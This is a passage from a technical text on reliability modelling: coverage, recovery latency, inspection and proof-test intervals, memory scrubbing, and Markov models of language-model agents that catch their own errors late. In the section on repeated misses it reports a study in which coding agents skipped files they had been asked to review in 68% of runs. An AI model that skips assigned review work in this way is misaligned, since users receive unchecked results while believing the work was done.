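An instantaneous jump moves every outcome forward to the moment of the fault. The model therefore includes some failures that would have happened after the mission ended. It also exposes the system to further faults in its weakened state slightly too early. Both effects increase the calculated probability of failure, so the approximation is conservative.

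McGough, Smotherman and Trivedi (1985), in *Conservativeness of Reliability Estimates Based on Instantaneous Coverage*, showed that instantaneous coverage gives a lower bound on reliability. Shooman mentions that someone found a flaw in a proof by McGough and Trivedi, which may be a different proof, and that White proved the result independently. White (1991), in *An error bound for instantaneous coverage*, derived a limit on how much instantaneous coverage overestimates unreliability in semi-Markov models.

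The error is usually tiny when recovery is fast. Shooman checked one of White's examples, in which four computers each fail at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and recovery takes 3.6 seconds on average. Shooman calculated the probability that, within an hour, a second fault arrives during recovery from the first. Shooman reported identical results with and without the jump, but White pointed out a probable typing error in the program. Shooman's equations give 2.994 × 10⁻⁹ for the full chain and 2.997 × 10⁻⁹ for the jump model, a difference of 0.1%.

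That is roughly the ratio of the recovery time to the length of the mission. If recovery took an hour on average, the same equations would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the full chain and 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the jump model, which is 2.7 times as high. The jump model's estimate would still be conservative, but too inaccurate for comparing designs. Behavioral decomposition is therefore a poor choice for latent errors that can last for much of a mission.

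The safe direction also depends on the system continuing to work during recovery and on the exit probabilities being right. If an aircraft cannot tolerate three seconds without control, the recovery model must assign any recovery that takes at least that long to exit S. In the memory example, the probability of system failure is almost proportional to P(S), so an experiment that underestimated P(S) by half would lead the model to underestimate the probability of system failure by about half, and no theorem about jumps rules out this error.

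White's main criticism, in a 1989 draft review quoted by Shooman, was that HARP's construction "does not always reproduce the intended reliability model". White found that HARP's results for a model of SIFT were a thousand to a million times too high, though another example gave good agreement. A second draft, by Hayhurst, Butler and Johnson of NASA, compared HARP with SURE and two other NASA programs. The three NASA programs agreed with one another, but HARP often differed from them.

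One source of error is the choice of which second faults interfere with recovery. The analyst can specify them individually or set HARP to treat all of them as interfering. Shooman gives the example of a system with two processors and two memories, which fails only if it loses both units of the same kind. Only two of the six possible pairs of faults are fatal, so counting all six would make the estimated probability of failure about three times too high when faults are rare. HARP applies this assumption only to faults that arrive during recovery, but in a highly reliable system those faults may account for most of the risk.

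Shooman accepted many of the criticisms of HARP and concluded that it was not mature enough to become a standard, but questioned some of the evidence against it. If the three programs that agreed were built on the same approach, Shooman argued, their agreement counted as one result against HARP's, and an analytical solution would be better evidence. Shooman also argued that analysts should compare HARP with the alternatives they actually had, which were often rough approximations. When Shooman asked whether the instantaneous-jump technique was still useful despite HARP's problems, White replied that its usefulness was already known and cited White's own 1986 paper, which proved the jumps conservative. The two therefore did not disagree about the basic method. Geist tried to improve the method's implementation with XHARP, a program that takes a model of the full system and does the decomposition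 automatically.

HARP can also overestimate reliability when users select its SAME option, which keeps models small by counting only second faults in the same kind of component as the first. Butler, Hayhurst and Johnson (1998) show in *A Note About HARP's State Trimming Method* that the program can then remove too many states. The HARP manual includes a warning about this problem.

It can be hard to tell which states are safe to remove. Shooman suggested that states further along the chain are less probable because they require more faults. White answered with a counterexample, a system of five voting computers that removes faulty ones until a single computer is left. Defeating the vote takes three overlapping faults while five computers are running, but only two once four are running. If recovery takes 3.6 seconds and the flight lasts ten hours, failure at the four-computer stage is about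 5,000 times more likely than at the five-computer stage, although it comes later in the chain.

Shooman also warned that a wrong description of the system can cause larger errors than the software does. For example, a system that needs two working units and has one spare has a 9.1% chance of still working after twice the mean life of a unit if the spare cannot fail while it waits, and a 5.0% chance if it can. An analyst who confused these two cases would be wrong by a factor of 1.8, however accurately the program solved the model.

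## Semi-Markov models: what slow detection costs

After an error occurs, the system has a limited time to deal with it. Let L be the time until lock-in, when repair becomes impossible, and let D be the time the system takes to detect the error and repair it. A bank might reach lock-in when it sends a wrong payment abroad, and a language-model agent when it sends an email that nobody can recall. The system covers the error if it finishes the repair before lock-in, so coverage is a probability:

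c = P(D < L)

In a semi-Markov model, the state "error present" has two exits, repair and loss, which statisticians call competing risks. The time to each exit can have any distribution.

We calculate c by multiplying the probability of each possible value t of D by the chance that L is longer than t, then adding the results. If D and L are independent, three cases have simple answers.

- **Exponential repair and exponential loss.** If the system repairs errors at rate δ and loses them at rate β, then c = ∫ δe^(−δt) · e^(−βt) dt = δ/(δ + β), with the integral running from zero to infinity. Repairs and losses together end errors at rate δ + β, and c is the repairs' share of that rate.
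- **Fixed delay and exponential loss.** If every repair takes exactly d, then c = e^(−βd), the chance that no loss has happened by time d.
- **Fixed deadline.** If lock-in always comes at time w, then c = P(D ≤ w). With exponential repair, this is 1 − e^(−δw).

The table gives the coverage when lock-in comes after ten minutes, either on average or exactly.

| Mean of D (minutes) | Exponential D, exponential L | Fixed D, exponential L | Exponential D, fixed L | Fixed D, fixed L |
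|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.607 | 0.865 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.526 | 0.407 | 0.671 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.476 | 0.333 | 0.597 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.393 | 0 |

When the time to loss is exponential with rate β, any detection delay D lowers coverage. If D is short, the share of errors lost is about β times the mean of D, so halving the delay roughly halves the losses. If the delay is fixed and the deadline is fixed at, say, ten minutes, shortening the delay from eleven minutes to nine raises coverage from 0 to 1, and shortening it further to one minute has no effect.

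### Fixed and variable delays

When loss is exponential, a fixed delay always gives lower coverage than an exponential delay with the same mean. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which concerns convex functions, those whose graphs curve upwards. The average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average. Since e^(−βt) is convex in t,

c = E[e^(−βD)] ≥ e^(−βE[D])

The right-hand side is the coverage for a fixed delay with the same mean, so a fixed delay gives the lowest coverage of any delay distribution with that mean.

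For example, with β = 0.1 per minute, a fixed delay of ten minutes gives coverage of 0.37. If the system instead repairs half of all errors immediately and the other half after 20 minutes, the mean delay is still ten minutes but coverage is 0.57. The chance of a timely repair rises by 0.63 for the errors repaired immediately and falls by only 0.23 for the errors repaired later, because most of them would have reached lock-in within ten minutes anyway.

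This rule fails when lock-in happens at a fixed deadline w. The chance that lock-in has not yet happened is then 1 until w and 0 afterwards, which is not a convex function. A fixed delay is the best distribution if it is shorter than w and the worst if it is longer. Many real losses probably fall between this case and the convex one, for instance when damage has to build up before it becomes irreparable.

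Which of two detectors covers more errors can depend on how the deadline is distributed. With a deadline of exactly 60 seconds, the once-a-minute self-test from the first section covers every error, while a detector with exponential delays and the same 30-second mean covers 86%. If the deadline is instead exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 seconds, the self-test covers 63% and the other detector 67%.

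The shape of the distribution matters less when repair is much faster than loss, as the first row of the table shows for exponential L. Similarly, a sensitivity study in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage* found that latency could have an extremely large effect on dependability, but that the shape of its distribution had only a minor effect in systems that eventually cover nearly all errors. The paper therefore proposes a simple model with exponential latency. High eventual coverage matters because a detector that never finds some errors has an infinite mean delay. In that case, one has to calculate c for the errors it does find, then multiply by their share of all errors.

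### Measuring repair times when some errors are lost

An experimenter can measure a repair time only if the repair happens before lock-in. Butler and Johnson point out that the observed times are therefore conditional, and that their mean can differ from the mean of the underlying process.

Suppose that repair and loss both have a rate of 0.1 per minute. Half of all errors are then lost, and the repairs that do happen take 1/(δ + β), or five minutes, on average. Without interruption, repairs would take ten minutes on average. An engineer who put five minutes into the formula would calculate a coverage of 0.67 instead of the true value of 0.5.

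Including the time spent on the lost errors corrects the estimate. If repair times are exponential, the best estimate of δ is the number of repairs divided by the total open time of all errors. In this example, 100 errors would have about 50 repairs in 500 minutes, which gives the correct rate of 0.1 per minute.

### A second fault during recovery

In a voting system, the danger is a near-coincident fault, one that arrives before the system has removed the first faulty computer, so L is the time until the next fault. Geist's *Sufficiency and Necessity in Reliability Modeling* defines coverage as the probability that recovery takes no longer than L. If interfering faults arrive at rate γ and recovery takes time R, this probability is E[e^(−γR)], the Laplace transform of R's distribution evaluated at γ.

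For three voting processors, the upper bound from the previous section is also a good approximation when recovery is fast. If each processor fails at rate λ, a flight lasts T hours and recovery takes μ hours on average, the probability of system failure from a near-coincident fault is about

3λT × 2λμ = 6λ²Tμ

With λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour and a ten-hour flight, the system has an average of 0.003 first faults per flight. If recovery takes one second, the system is vulnerable for an average of three milliseconds per flight, and the failure probability is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If recovery takes one minute, the probability is 60 times as high. That is 10⁻⁸, ten times the usual target for flight-critical electronics.

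The formula uses only the mean recovery time. The exact solution also depends on whether recovery times are fixed or random, and Shooman criticised a NASA draft for giving mean recovery times without making clear which applied. For the three processors with one-second recovery, using exponentially distributed times instead of fixed ones changes the result by only about 0.001%.

Faster recovery eventually stops helping, because Butler and Johnson's model also includes the chance that all three processors fail one after another. That chance is about λ³T³, or 10⁻⁹, however fast recovery is. It equals the risk that does depend on recovery time when recovery takes six seconds. Butler and Johnson write that diminishing returns typically begin at recovery rates too high for real machines, but the rate here seems achievable, since their own examples include mean recovery times of less than a second.

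They also analyse a model of SIFT, the experimental flight computer, which starts with six processors and can tolerate two faulty ones at once. The table compares SIFT with the three processors, giving upper bounds on the probability that each system fails from any cause during a ten-hour flight. In this model, SIFT's processors have a failure rate five times that of the other three.

| Mean recovery time | Three processors, λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour | SIFT, λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
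|---|---|---|
| 0.36 seconds | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 3.6 seconds | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 36 seconds | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 minutes | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

In SIFT, reducing recovery time from 3.6 seconds to 0.36 seconds lowers the bound by only about a quarter, because most of the remaining risk comes from the machine running out of processors. Reducing it from six minutes to 36 seconds lowers the bound by a factor of about 21.

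The semi-Markov model of SIFT is slightly pessimistic about overlapping faults. When a second fault arrives, the model moves to a new state that does not record how far recovery from the first fault has progressed. Butler and Johnson note that the model therefore overestimates the time needed to remove the first faulty processor.

A more serious problem is that the vulnerable period starts when the fault occurs, not when the vote first exposes it. A processor with a damaged circuit may give correct answers until a program uses that circuit. Suppose the three-processor system removes 99% of faulty processors in one second, but the other 1% stay hidden for an hour on average. If a second fault is fatal when it occurs before the first faulty processor is removed, the risk from near-coincident faults rises from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, and the hidden faults account for 97% of it. An experiment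 that stops timing after a minute would therefore miss most of the risk. Although variable delays are better than fixed ones with the same mean, a few very long delays can raise the mean enough to outweigh this advantage.

### When a second fault is not fatal

Butler and Johnson treat two faulty processors out of three as a system failure, but acknowledge that this is conservative, because the vote can still mask both faults if they produce errors at different times or in different places in memory. To model this, an analyst would have to estimate how often two faults defeat the vote, which probably depends on the software that is running. An estimate that was too low would make the model overstate reliability, so Butler and Johnson prefer the pessimistic assumption for life-critical systems.

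The design may also limit which second faults are fatal. Dugan and colleagues call two faults "critically coupled" if the second is fatal when it arrives during recovery from the first. In their machine with three processors and two memories, a processor fault during recovery from a memory fault stops the system, but a memory fault during recovery from a processor fault does not. The probability of a fatal near-coincident fault is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with a total failure probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, so a better model of second faults would barely change the result for this machine.

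Geist gives two examples in which the assumption does make a difference. One is a system with two groups of three processors, and either group can keep it running. Each processor has a failure rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and recovery takes half a second on average. A second fault in the same group shuts down only that group, while a second fault in the other group stops the whole system.

After the first fault, two processors remain in the faulty processor's group and three in the other, so a second fault during recovery is fatal in three cases out of five. Treating all five as fatal raises the calculated failure probability for a 100-hour mission from 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, an error of 21%. For a 500-hour mission the error is only about 0.2%, because failures from running out of processors are far more common by then.

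The error is much larger in Geist's other example, three voting processors with a spare that stays switched off until needed. While the spare is starting up, it fails at 100 times a processor's normal rate. If it fails then, the real system can continue on a single processor, but a model that treats any second fault as fatal counts this as a system failure. For a ten-hour mission, the model gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, ten times the exact value of 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹. For a 100-hour mission, the model's estimate is only 11% too high.

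An engineer who relied on the pessimistic model might therefore reject the spare even though the design is ten times safer than calculated. Geist's method corrects this by sending each kind of second fault to the state it actually leads to. It adds no states to the simplified model, and its estimates for both examples are within 0.01% of the exact values Geist reports at ten and 100 hours.

### Retrying before removing a component

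A second fault is only one of the events that can disrupt recovery. Dugan and Trivedi examine two types of interfering event and give methods that work whether the events are random or deterministic. If a random event at rate β and a fixed deadline w both threaten recovery, and recovery is exponential with rate δ, the coverage is

c = [δ/(δ + β)] × (1 − e^(−(δ + β)w))

The first factor is the coverage without a deadline. The second allows for the errors that are still open when the deadline arrives.

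Recovery can create risks. When a system detects an error, it can retry the operation in case the fault was transient, or remove the component immediately. Retrying seems the obvious choice, since most faults are transient. *Evaluation of Fault Tolerance Latency from Real-Time Application's Perspectives* (Kim and Shin, 2000) puts the share of non-permanent faults at more than 90%, so a system that removed a component after every error would discard mostly healthy ones.

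Dugan and Trivedi found that attempting transient recovery first can make the system less reliable. If the fault is still present during the retry, it may produce another error, which the detector may miss. Unless detection is nearly perfect, that risk can outweigh the benefit of keeping the component.

An invented example shows how good detection has to be. Two processors each have a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and one produces an error with five hours of flight left. If the system removes that processor, the other has a 0.0005 chance of failing before the flight ends. If the system retries instead, the fault has a one-in-three chance of still being active and causing another error. The system removes the processor if it detects this second error, and fails if it does not. If the fault has gone, both processors continue and the remaining risk is negligible.

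| Detection coverage during the retry | Chance of failure if the system retries | Chance of failure if it removes the processor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0035 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

Retrying is the better choice only if detection coverage exceeds about 0.999. On a long mission, retrying can be better at lower coverage because a spare processor is worth more. With 1,000 hours left, removal would leave a failure probability of about 0.095, while retrying at a detection coverage of 0.99 would reduce it to about 0.04, if the system covers all later faults.

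### Deadlines in control systems

Retries also take time, which matters in a system that controls a physical process. Kim and Shin define the control system deadline as the longest time that an aircraft or industrial plant can stay within its allowed states without correct output from its computer. They compare this deadline with the time from when an error occurs to full recovery. This is the fixed-deadline case, in which coverage is P(D ≤ w).

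They calculate the distribution of D by listing the possible sequences of recovery stages. For each sequence, they combine the distributions of the stage times to get the distribution of the total time, then weight it by the sequence's probability. The method assumes that stage times are independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

A successful retry takes only as long as the fault lasts, but an unsuccessful one uses up the whole period allowed for retries before another method can start. Replacing a component is usually the slowest stage, because the system may have to connect and test a spare, then load its programs and data and initialise its software. Masking an error by majority vote takes almost no time, so extra hardware suits a tight deadline better than retries.

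The processor recovery procedure from the previous section shows how much the deadline can matter. In Dugan and colleagues' example, the wait and the retries take up to 0.6 seconds, and returning to a checkpoint and repeating the work takes two more. The last resort, removing the processor, succeeds 87.5% of the time. If removal takes half a second, the procedure recovers from only about 15% of faults within one second and 70% within three, and it reaches its final coverage of 96% only after 3.1 seconds. Removing the processor immediately would give 87.5% coverage after half a second. Immediate removal is therefore far better with a one-second deadline, but with a four-second deadline the longer procedure covers more faults and keeps more processors.

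### The fault-tolerant time interval in road vehicles

Car and truck makers set such a deadline during design. ISO 26262, the international standard for vehicle electronics safety, calls it the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) cites the standard's definition of it as the minimum time from a fault's occurrence to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react to it within this interval.

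The deadline is conservative because it is defined as a minimum. The same steering fault may become dangerous within a second on a narrow road but only after several seconds on an empty one, and the interval has to allow for the narrow road. L still varies in practice, but designers replace it with its shortest plausible value.

In safety guidance for one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments divides the available time between detecting the fault and reacting to it. The chip has to run its self-checks often enough to detect the fault and enter a safe state before the interval ends. The guidance compares the interval to the "process safety time" in IEC 61508, a broader standard for the safety of electronic systems.

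Suppose the interval is one second, a check runs every 0.4 seconds, and the vehicle needs another 0.4 seconds to reach a safe state. If the check itself takes negligible time, detection and response together take at most 0.8 seconds, so the vehicle meets the deadline for every fault that the check can detect. A detector with exponential delays could not guarantee this, however short its mean delay. If the check can detect only 99% of faults, coverage is 0.99, and more frequent checks would not improve it.

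The length of the interval is harder to decide. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it appropriately but gives them very little guidance. According to the 2024 paper, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins.

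*Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) proposes reducing the guesswork for commercial trucks by calculating how the vehicle would move. In a simplified example, a fault makes a truck accelerate sideways at a constant rate a, and the hazard begins once the truck has drifted a distance x, so the interval is √(2x/a) seconds. With a = 1 metre per second squared and x = 0.5 metres, the interval is one second, and a system that needs up to 0.8 seconds is fast enough. If the engineers decide that the hazard begins at 0.25 metres, the interval is 0.71 seconds, and the same system is too slow.

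## Inspection models: how often to look for hidden errors

Some errors, such as a flipped bit in an archived file or a seized emergency valve, produce no symptom until someone needs the file or valve. Only a scheduled check will find them earlier, so their detection latency depends on how often the check runs. Inspection models calculate the checking interval that best balances the time and money spent on checks against the damage errors do before they are found.

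### The delay before detection

The once-a-minute self-test from the first section finds errors after 30 seconds on average. In general, suppose a check runs every T steps and finds every error present. If errors are equally likely at any point between checks, the mean delay before detection is T/2.

Now suppose each check finds an error with probability c, independently of earlier checks. Here c is the detection coverage of a single check, not the coverage of the whole recovery process. Finding an error takes 1/c checks on average. The wait for the first check is T/2 on average, and each further check adds T:

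E[D] = T/2 + T(1/c − 1) = T(1/c − 1/2)

If a check misses one error in ten (c = 0.9), the mean delay is only 22% longer than with a perfect check. At c = 0.5 it is three times as long, or 1.5T.

The formula fails if the check misses the same errors every time. A spelling checker that accepts "form" where the writer meant "from" will accept it every time it runs. Such an error remains until something else finds it or the run ends.

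In a 300-step run, a check every eight steps might find half of all errors on the first pass. If its misses are random, the mean delay is about 12 steps. If it always finds the same half, those errors wait four steps on average, but the others go undetected for an average of 150 steps, so the mean is 77. Measuring detection coverage once cannot distinguish these cases, but running the check again on the errors it missed can.

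Repeated misses are a particular concern with agents because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a verifier often has the same information as the agent whose work it checks. They also cite a study in which coding agents, in 68% of runs, skipped files they had been asked to review. If an agent skips the same files each time, further reviews will not find the errors in them.

### The cheapest interval

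Let k be the cost of a check, q the chance per step of a new error, and g the damage an undetected error does per step. The average cost per step is

k/T + qgT(1/c − 1/2)

The first term is the cost of checking, which falls as T grows, and the second is the damage, which rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T* = √(k / (qg(1/c − 1/2)))

With k = 2, q = 0.02 and g = 1, the best interval is about 14 steps for a perfect check and 8 for a check with c = 0.5. So for the same k, a weaker check should run more often than a perfect one if its misses are random, but less often if it always misses the same errors, because each check then has fewer errors to find. The table compares the three cases for a 300-step run.

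| Check | Cheapest interval (steps) | Total cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 14 | 0.28 |
| Finds each error with probability 0.5, independently each time | 8 | 0.49 |
| Always finds the same half of errors | 20 | 1.70 |

In the last row, errors that the check can never find account for 1.50 of the cost. Changing the interval does not reduce that part, so a different kind of check is needed.

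Rough estimates of q and g are usually good enough. Misjudging q by a factor of four makes the interval twice or half as long as the best one, which raises the cost by only 25%. The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, so it does not apply when lock-in comes at a fixed deadline.

### Barlow and Proschan's inspection policies

The standard inspection model comes from a 1963 paper by Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, and is also covered in Barlow and Proschan's 1965 textbook *Mathematical Theory of Reliability*. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes a single unit that fails at a random time, where only an inspection reveals the failure. The aim is to choose inspection times that minimise the expected cost of inspections and downtime until the failure is detected. With a constant hazard and the costs above, the exact solution is to run a perfect check every 13.5 steps,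 close to the 14 given by the square-root formula.

If the unit wears out with age, the gaps between inspections should shrink. In one of Kaio and Osaki's examples, the mean life is 200 time units, an inspection costs 20 and downtime costs 1 per time unit. The best schedule has inspections at times 123, 200, 270 and 337, and then at still shorter intervals.

Finding the best checking schedule takes trial and error. Keller simplified the problem in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* by treating checks as a continuous density, measured as the number of checks per unit of time. In Kaio and Osaki's version, the density is proportional to the square root of the current hazard, so checks should be twice as frequent when the hazard is four times as high. They compared three approximate schedules with the best one, and each cost at most 0.5% more.

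They also allow for inspections that miss failures, and their result contains the same factor, 1/c − 1/2. In a related model with a constant hazard, the first interval should be longer than the rest because a new unit is known to work, while a unit that has passed a fallible inspection may already have failed. In their example, with a hazard of 0.02 and a 10% chance of a miss, the first inspection comes after 15.1 time units and later ones every 13.4.

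### Checking agents

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy in which an agent checks its work every T steps and, if it finds an error, discards and redoes everything since the last successful check. When errors are rare, the optimal interval is about √(k/q), with k measured in model calls. For a perfect check with g = 1, the earlier formula gives √(2k/q), which is 41% longer. It is longer because that formula counts only the delay before detection, which averages T/2 steps, whereas this agent has to redo all T steps wherever the error occurred.

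The researchers tested the policy on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, in which the model made an error at 4.9% of steps. A program checked the results perfectly, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The intervals that used the fewest model calls in total, of the intervals they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. This is a favourable case, because repeating arithmetic has no side effects.

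According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a check that runs as code takes microseconds, while one that relies on a language model's judgment takes seconds and uses tokens. If a model check uses a million times the resources of a code check, the square-root formula makes the interval between model checks a thousand times as long. A sensible design would therefore run code checks at every step and use model judges sparingly.

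When a person does the checking, the main drawback of each check is the time it takes that person. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this kind to decide when an agent should stop and ask its user for confirmation. In an experiment with 48 participants, intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

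Without reminders, coding agents seldom check their work, for instance by running tests. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents based on seven different models followed only 6–14% of their editing turns with a recognised check in a later turn before editing again. Reminders after edits led to a check within two turns in 58–72% of cases. Whether the original frequency was too low depends on the resources a check uses and the damage an error does, but the agents evidently could have checked more often.

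### Proof tests in IEC 61508

Safety engineers use the same calculation for equipment that is idle until an emergency. Under IEC 61508, they separate dangerous failures by how they are detected. Automatic self-checks, called diagnostics, detect some of them quickly, and the share they detect is the diagnostic coverage. The others stay hidden until a proof test, such as closing an emergency valve once a year to see whether it moves.

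The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), guidance from an industry group, derives the basic formula. If undiagnosed failures occur at rate λ, the probability that the valve has failed is about λt at time t after a test. This probability rises linearly until the next test resets it to zero. If the time between tests is T, the average is λT/2, the failure rate multiplied by the mean delay before detection. This average unavailability is also the chance that the valve will not work in an emergency, known as the average probability of failure on demand.

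Suppose a valve has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, diagnostic coverage is 90%, and repairs take eight hours. Failures that the diagnostics detect make the valve unavailable for a fraction 9 × 10⁻⁷ × 8, or 7 × 10⁻⁶, of the time. With a yearly proof test, failures that the diagnostics miss add 10⁻⁷ × 8,760/2, or 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The missed 10% of failures therefore cause 98% of the unavailability.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, limits the formula to systems that face at most one emergency a year and at most two per proof-test interval. It also assumes that repairs are short compared with the interval. The formula is a linear approximation that works when λT is small. It overstates unavailability by about 3% at λT = 0.1 and by 36% at λT = 1.

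Proof tests can miss failures too. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* divides undiagnosed failures into those the proof test can find, which stay hidden for an average of T/2, and those it cannot, which stay hidden for an average of half the equipment's lifetime. If the yearly test finds only 90% of the valve's undiagnosed failures and the valve stays in service for 20 years, its unavailability rises from 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³. Testing twice a year would then reduce unavailability by only about 16%.

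Engineers normally choose the interval to meet a reliability target, not to minimise cost. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes this requirement from IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries. With λ = 10⁻⁷ per hour and a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, engineers must run a perfect test every 4,000 hours (about five and a half months). Doubling the failure rate would halve this interval but shorten the cheapest one by only 29%. Meeting a target therefore requires a better estimate of λ than minimising cost does. The 61508 Association warns that real failure rates often differ from the norm by up to a factor of three.

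The timing of tests also matters when two valves protect the same pipe and either can close it. If engineers test both valves on the same day, the pair's average unavailability is λ²T²/3. This is higher than the λ²T²/4 found by multiplying the valves' individual averages, because both valves are most likely to be in a failed state at the same time, just before a test. Testing them half an interval apart lowers the pair's average to 5λ²T²/24, a reduction of 37.5% with no extra tests.

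### Scrubbing computer memory

Memory chips often store each word of data with a code that can correct one wrong bit but only detect two. In *Reliability Models for SEC/DED Memory with Scrubbing in FPGA-based Designs*, Li, Nelson and Wirthlin (2012) explain that reading a word with one wrong bit produces the right output but leaves the stored copy wrong. If a second bit flips before anything rewrites the word, the code can no longer repair it. Scrubbing prevents this by reading each word, correcting it and writing it back.

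Saleh (1984), in *Transient Error Recovery Techniques for Pipelines and Memory Systems*, analysed scrubbing at fixed intervals and at random, exponentially distributed intervals. The standard formulas come from Saleh, Serrano and Patel (1990), in *Reliability of scrubbing recovery-techniques for memory systems*. Each of M words has N bits, and each bit flips at rate λ. A word acquires its first error at rate λN, and the chance of a second error before the next scrub is about λN times the mean delay. The memory as a whole therefore fails at rate

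M(λN)² × E[D]

With periodic scrubbing every T hours, E[D] is T/2 and the mean time to failure is 2/(Mλ²N²T). With random scrubbing at the same average rate, E[D] is T, so the mean time to failure is halved. The mean delay doubles because errors are more likely to fall in a long gap between scrubs than in a short one.

The table gives results for a million 72-bit words at about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per second, the error rate in one of Li and colleagues' examples. Without scrubbing, this memory would last about ten days on average.

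| Scrubbing | Mean life, one scrub a day | Mean life, one scrub an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 133 days | 8.8 years |
| Random | 67 days | 4.4 years |

These formulas assume that bits flip independently. A single particle that flips two bits in the same word immediately causes an error that the code cannot correct, however often the scrubber runs.

Random scrubbing is still useful because it can require no extra operations. Whenever a program writes new data to a word, it erases any error there. But programs write to some words far more often than others. Li and colleagues consider a memory of 100 words in which a fast word is rewritten once a second and a slow one 10,000 times less often. Replacing ten fast words with slow ones cuts the memory's mean life by a factor of 1,000, although the average write rate falls by only 10%. An hourly sweep of the whole memory would reduce the mean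 delay before an error in a slow word is erased from 10,000 seconds to about 1,600.

The choice is similar for disks, except that checking can itself cause damage. Schwarz, Xin and colleagues, in *Disk Scrubbing in Large Archival Storage Systems*, model archives whose disks are switched off most of the time, and estimate that switching them on and off causes about as much wear as running them. In one example, a region of a disk develops a bad block every 100,000 hours on average, and scrubs are 10,000 hours apart on average. By their formulas, the chance that the region has a bad block at a random moment is 4.8% with periodic scrubbing and 9.1% with random scrubbing. They propose delaying each scrub that falls due until the disk is next on for another reason. If the disk is used often enough, this works nearly as well as periodic scrubbing and needs no extra starts.

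## Markov models of agents that notice errors late

An agent keeps working while its errors go unnoticed, so detecting an error late can ruin the whole run. The three-state chain of Wang and colleagues, described in the first section, is a simple model of this. At each step, a clean run acquires an error with probability q, and a contaminated run is repaired with probability r or fails for good with probability b. The parameter r is the chance that the agent completes a repair, not just that it notices the error.

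### Coverage and mean life of a run

Repair and failure compete to end the contaminated state, so the coverage is

c = r/(r + b)

Let T₀ be the mean number of steps to failure for a clean run, and T₁ the same for a contaminated run. A clean run takes 1/q steps on average to acquire an error. A contaminated run stays that way for 1/(r + b) steps on average, then becomes clean again with probability r/(r + b). This gives two equations:

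T₀ = 1/q + T₁

T₁ = 1/(r + b) + [r/(r + b)]·T₀

Substituting the second into the first gives the mean life of a run:

T₀ = (q + r + b)/(qb)

In Wang and colleagues' example, with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the mean life from 53 steps to 220. These values are illustrative and do not come from real agents.

The mean life also equals 1/(q(1 − c)) + 1/b, where the first term is the average number of clean steps before failure and the second is the average number of contaminated steps. Without repair, the run in the example averages 33 clean steps and 20 contaminated ones. With r = 0.25, the average number of clean steps rises to 200, but the average number of contaminated steps stays at 20 because each one carries the same 5% risk of failure however often the agent repairs its errors.

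A run can survive to its last step and still be contaminated by an unresolved error. Without repair, about 11 runs in 100 survive 100 steps, and six of those are contaminated. With r = 0.25, about 64 survive, and six are contaminated. A user who cannot tell contaminated runs from correct ones would therefore get a wrong result from more than half of the surviving runs without repair, and from about one in eleven with r = 0.25.

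### The horizon rule

When errors are rare and quickly resolved, a run is clean nearly all the time and fails at a rate of about q(1 − c) per step. The chance of surviving N steps is then about e^(−q(1 − c)N), so half of all runs survive for

N ≈ 0.69/(q(1 − c)) steps

The table applies this rule to an agent that makes an error at 1% of steps.

| Coverage c | Steps that half of runs survive | Steps that 90% of runs survive |
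|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 139 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 6,930 | 1,050 |
| 0.999 | 69,300 | 10,500 |

Raising coverage from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long, the same gain as cutting the error rate to a tenth. Raising coverage from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the horizon by only 25%. The horizon depends on the share of errors that the agent fails to repair, as it did for the pair of computers with fast repair.

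The rule slightly underestimates the time to failure when errors are common. For q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.25, it gives 139 steps, while the full chain gives 153, because the rule leaves out the time a run spends contaminated before it fails.

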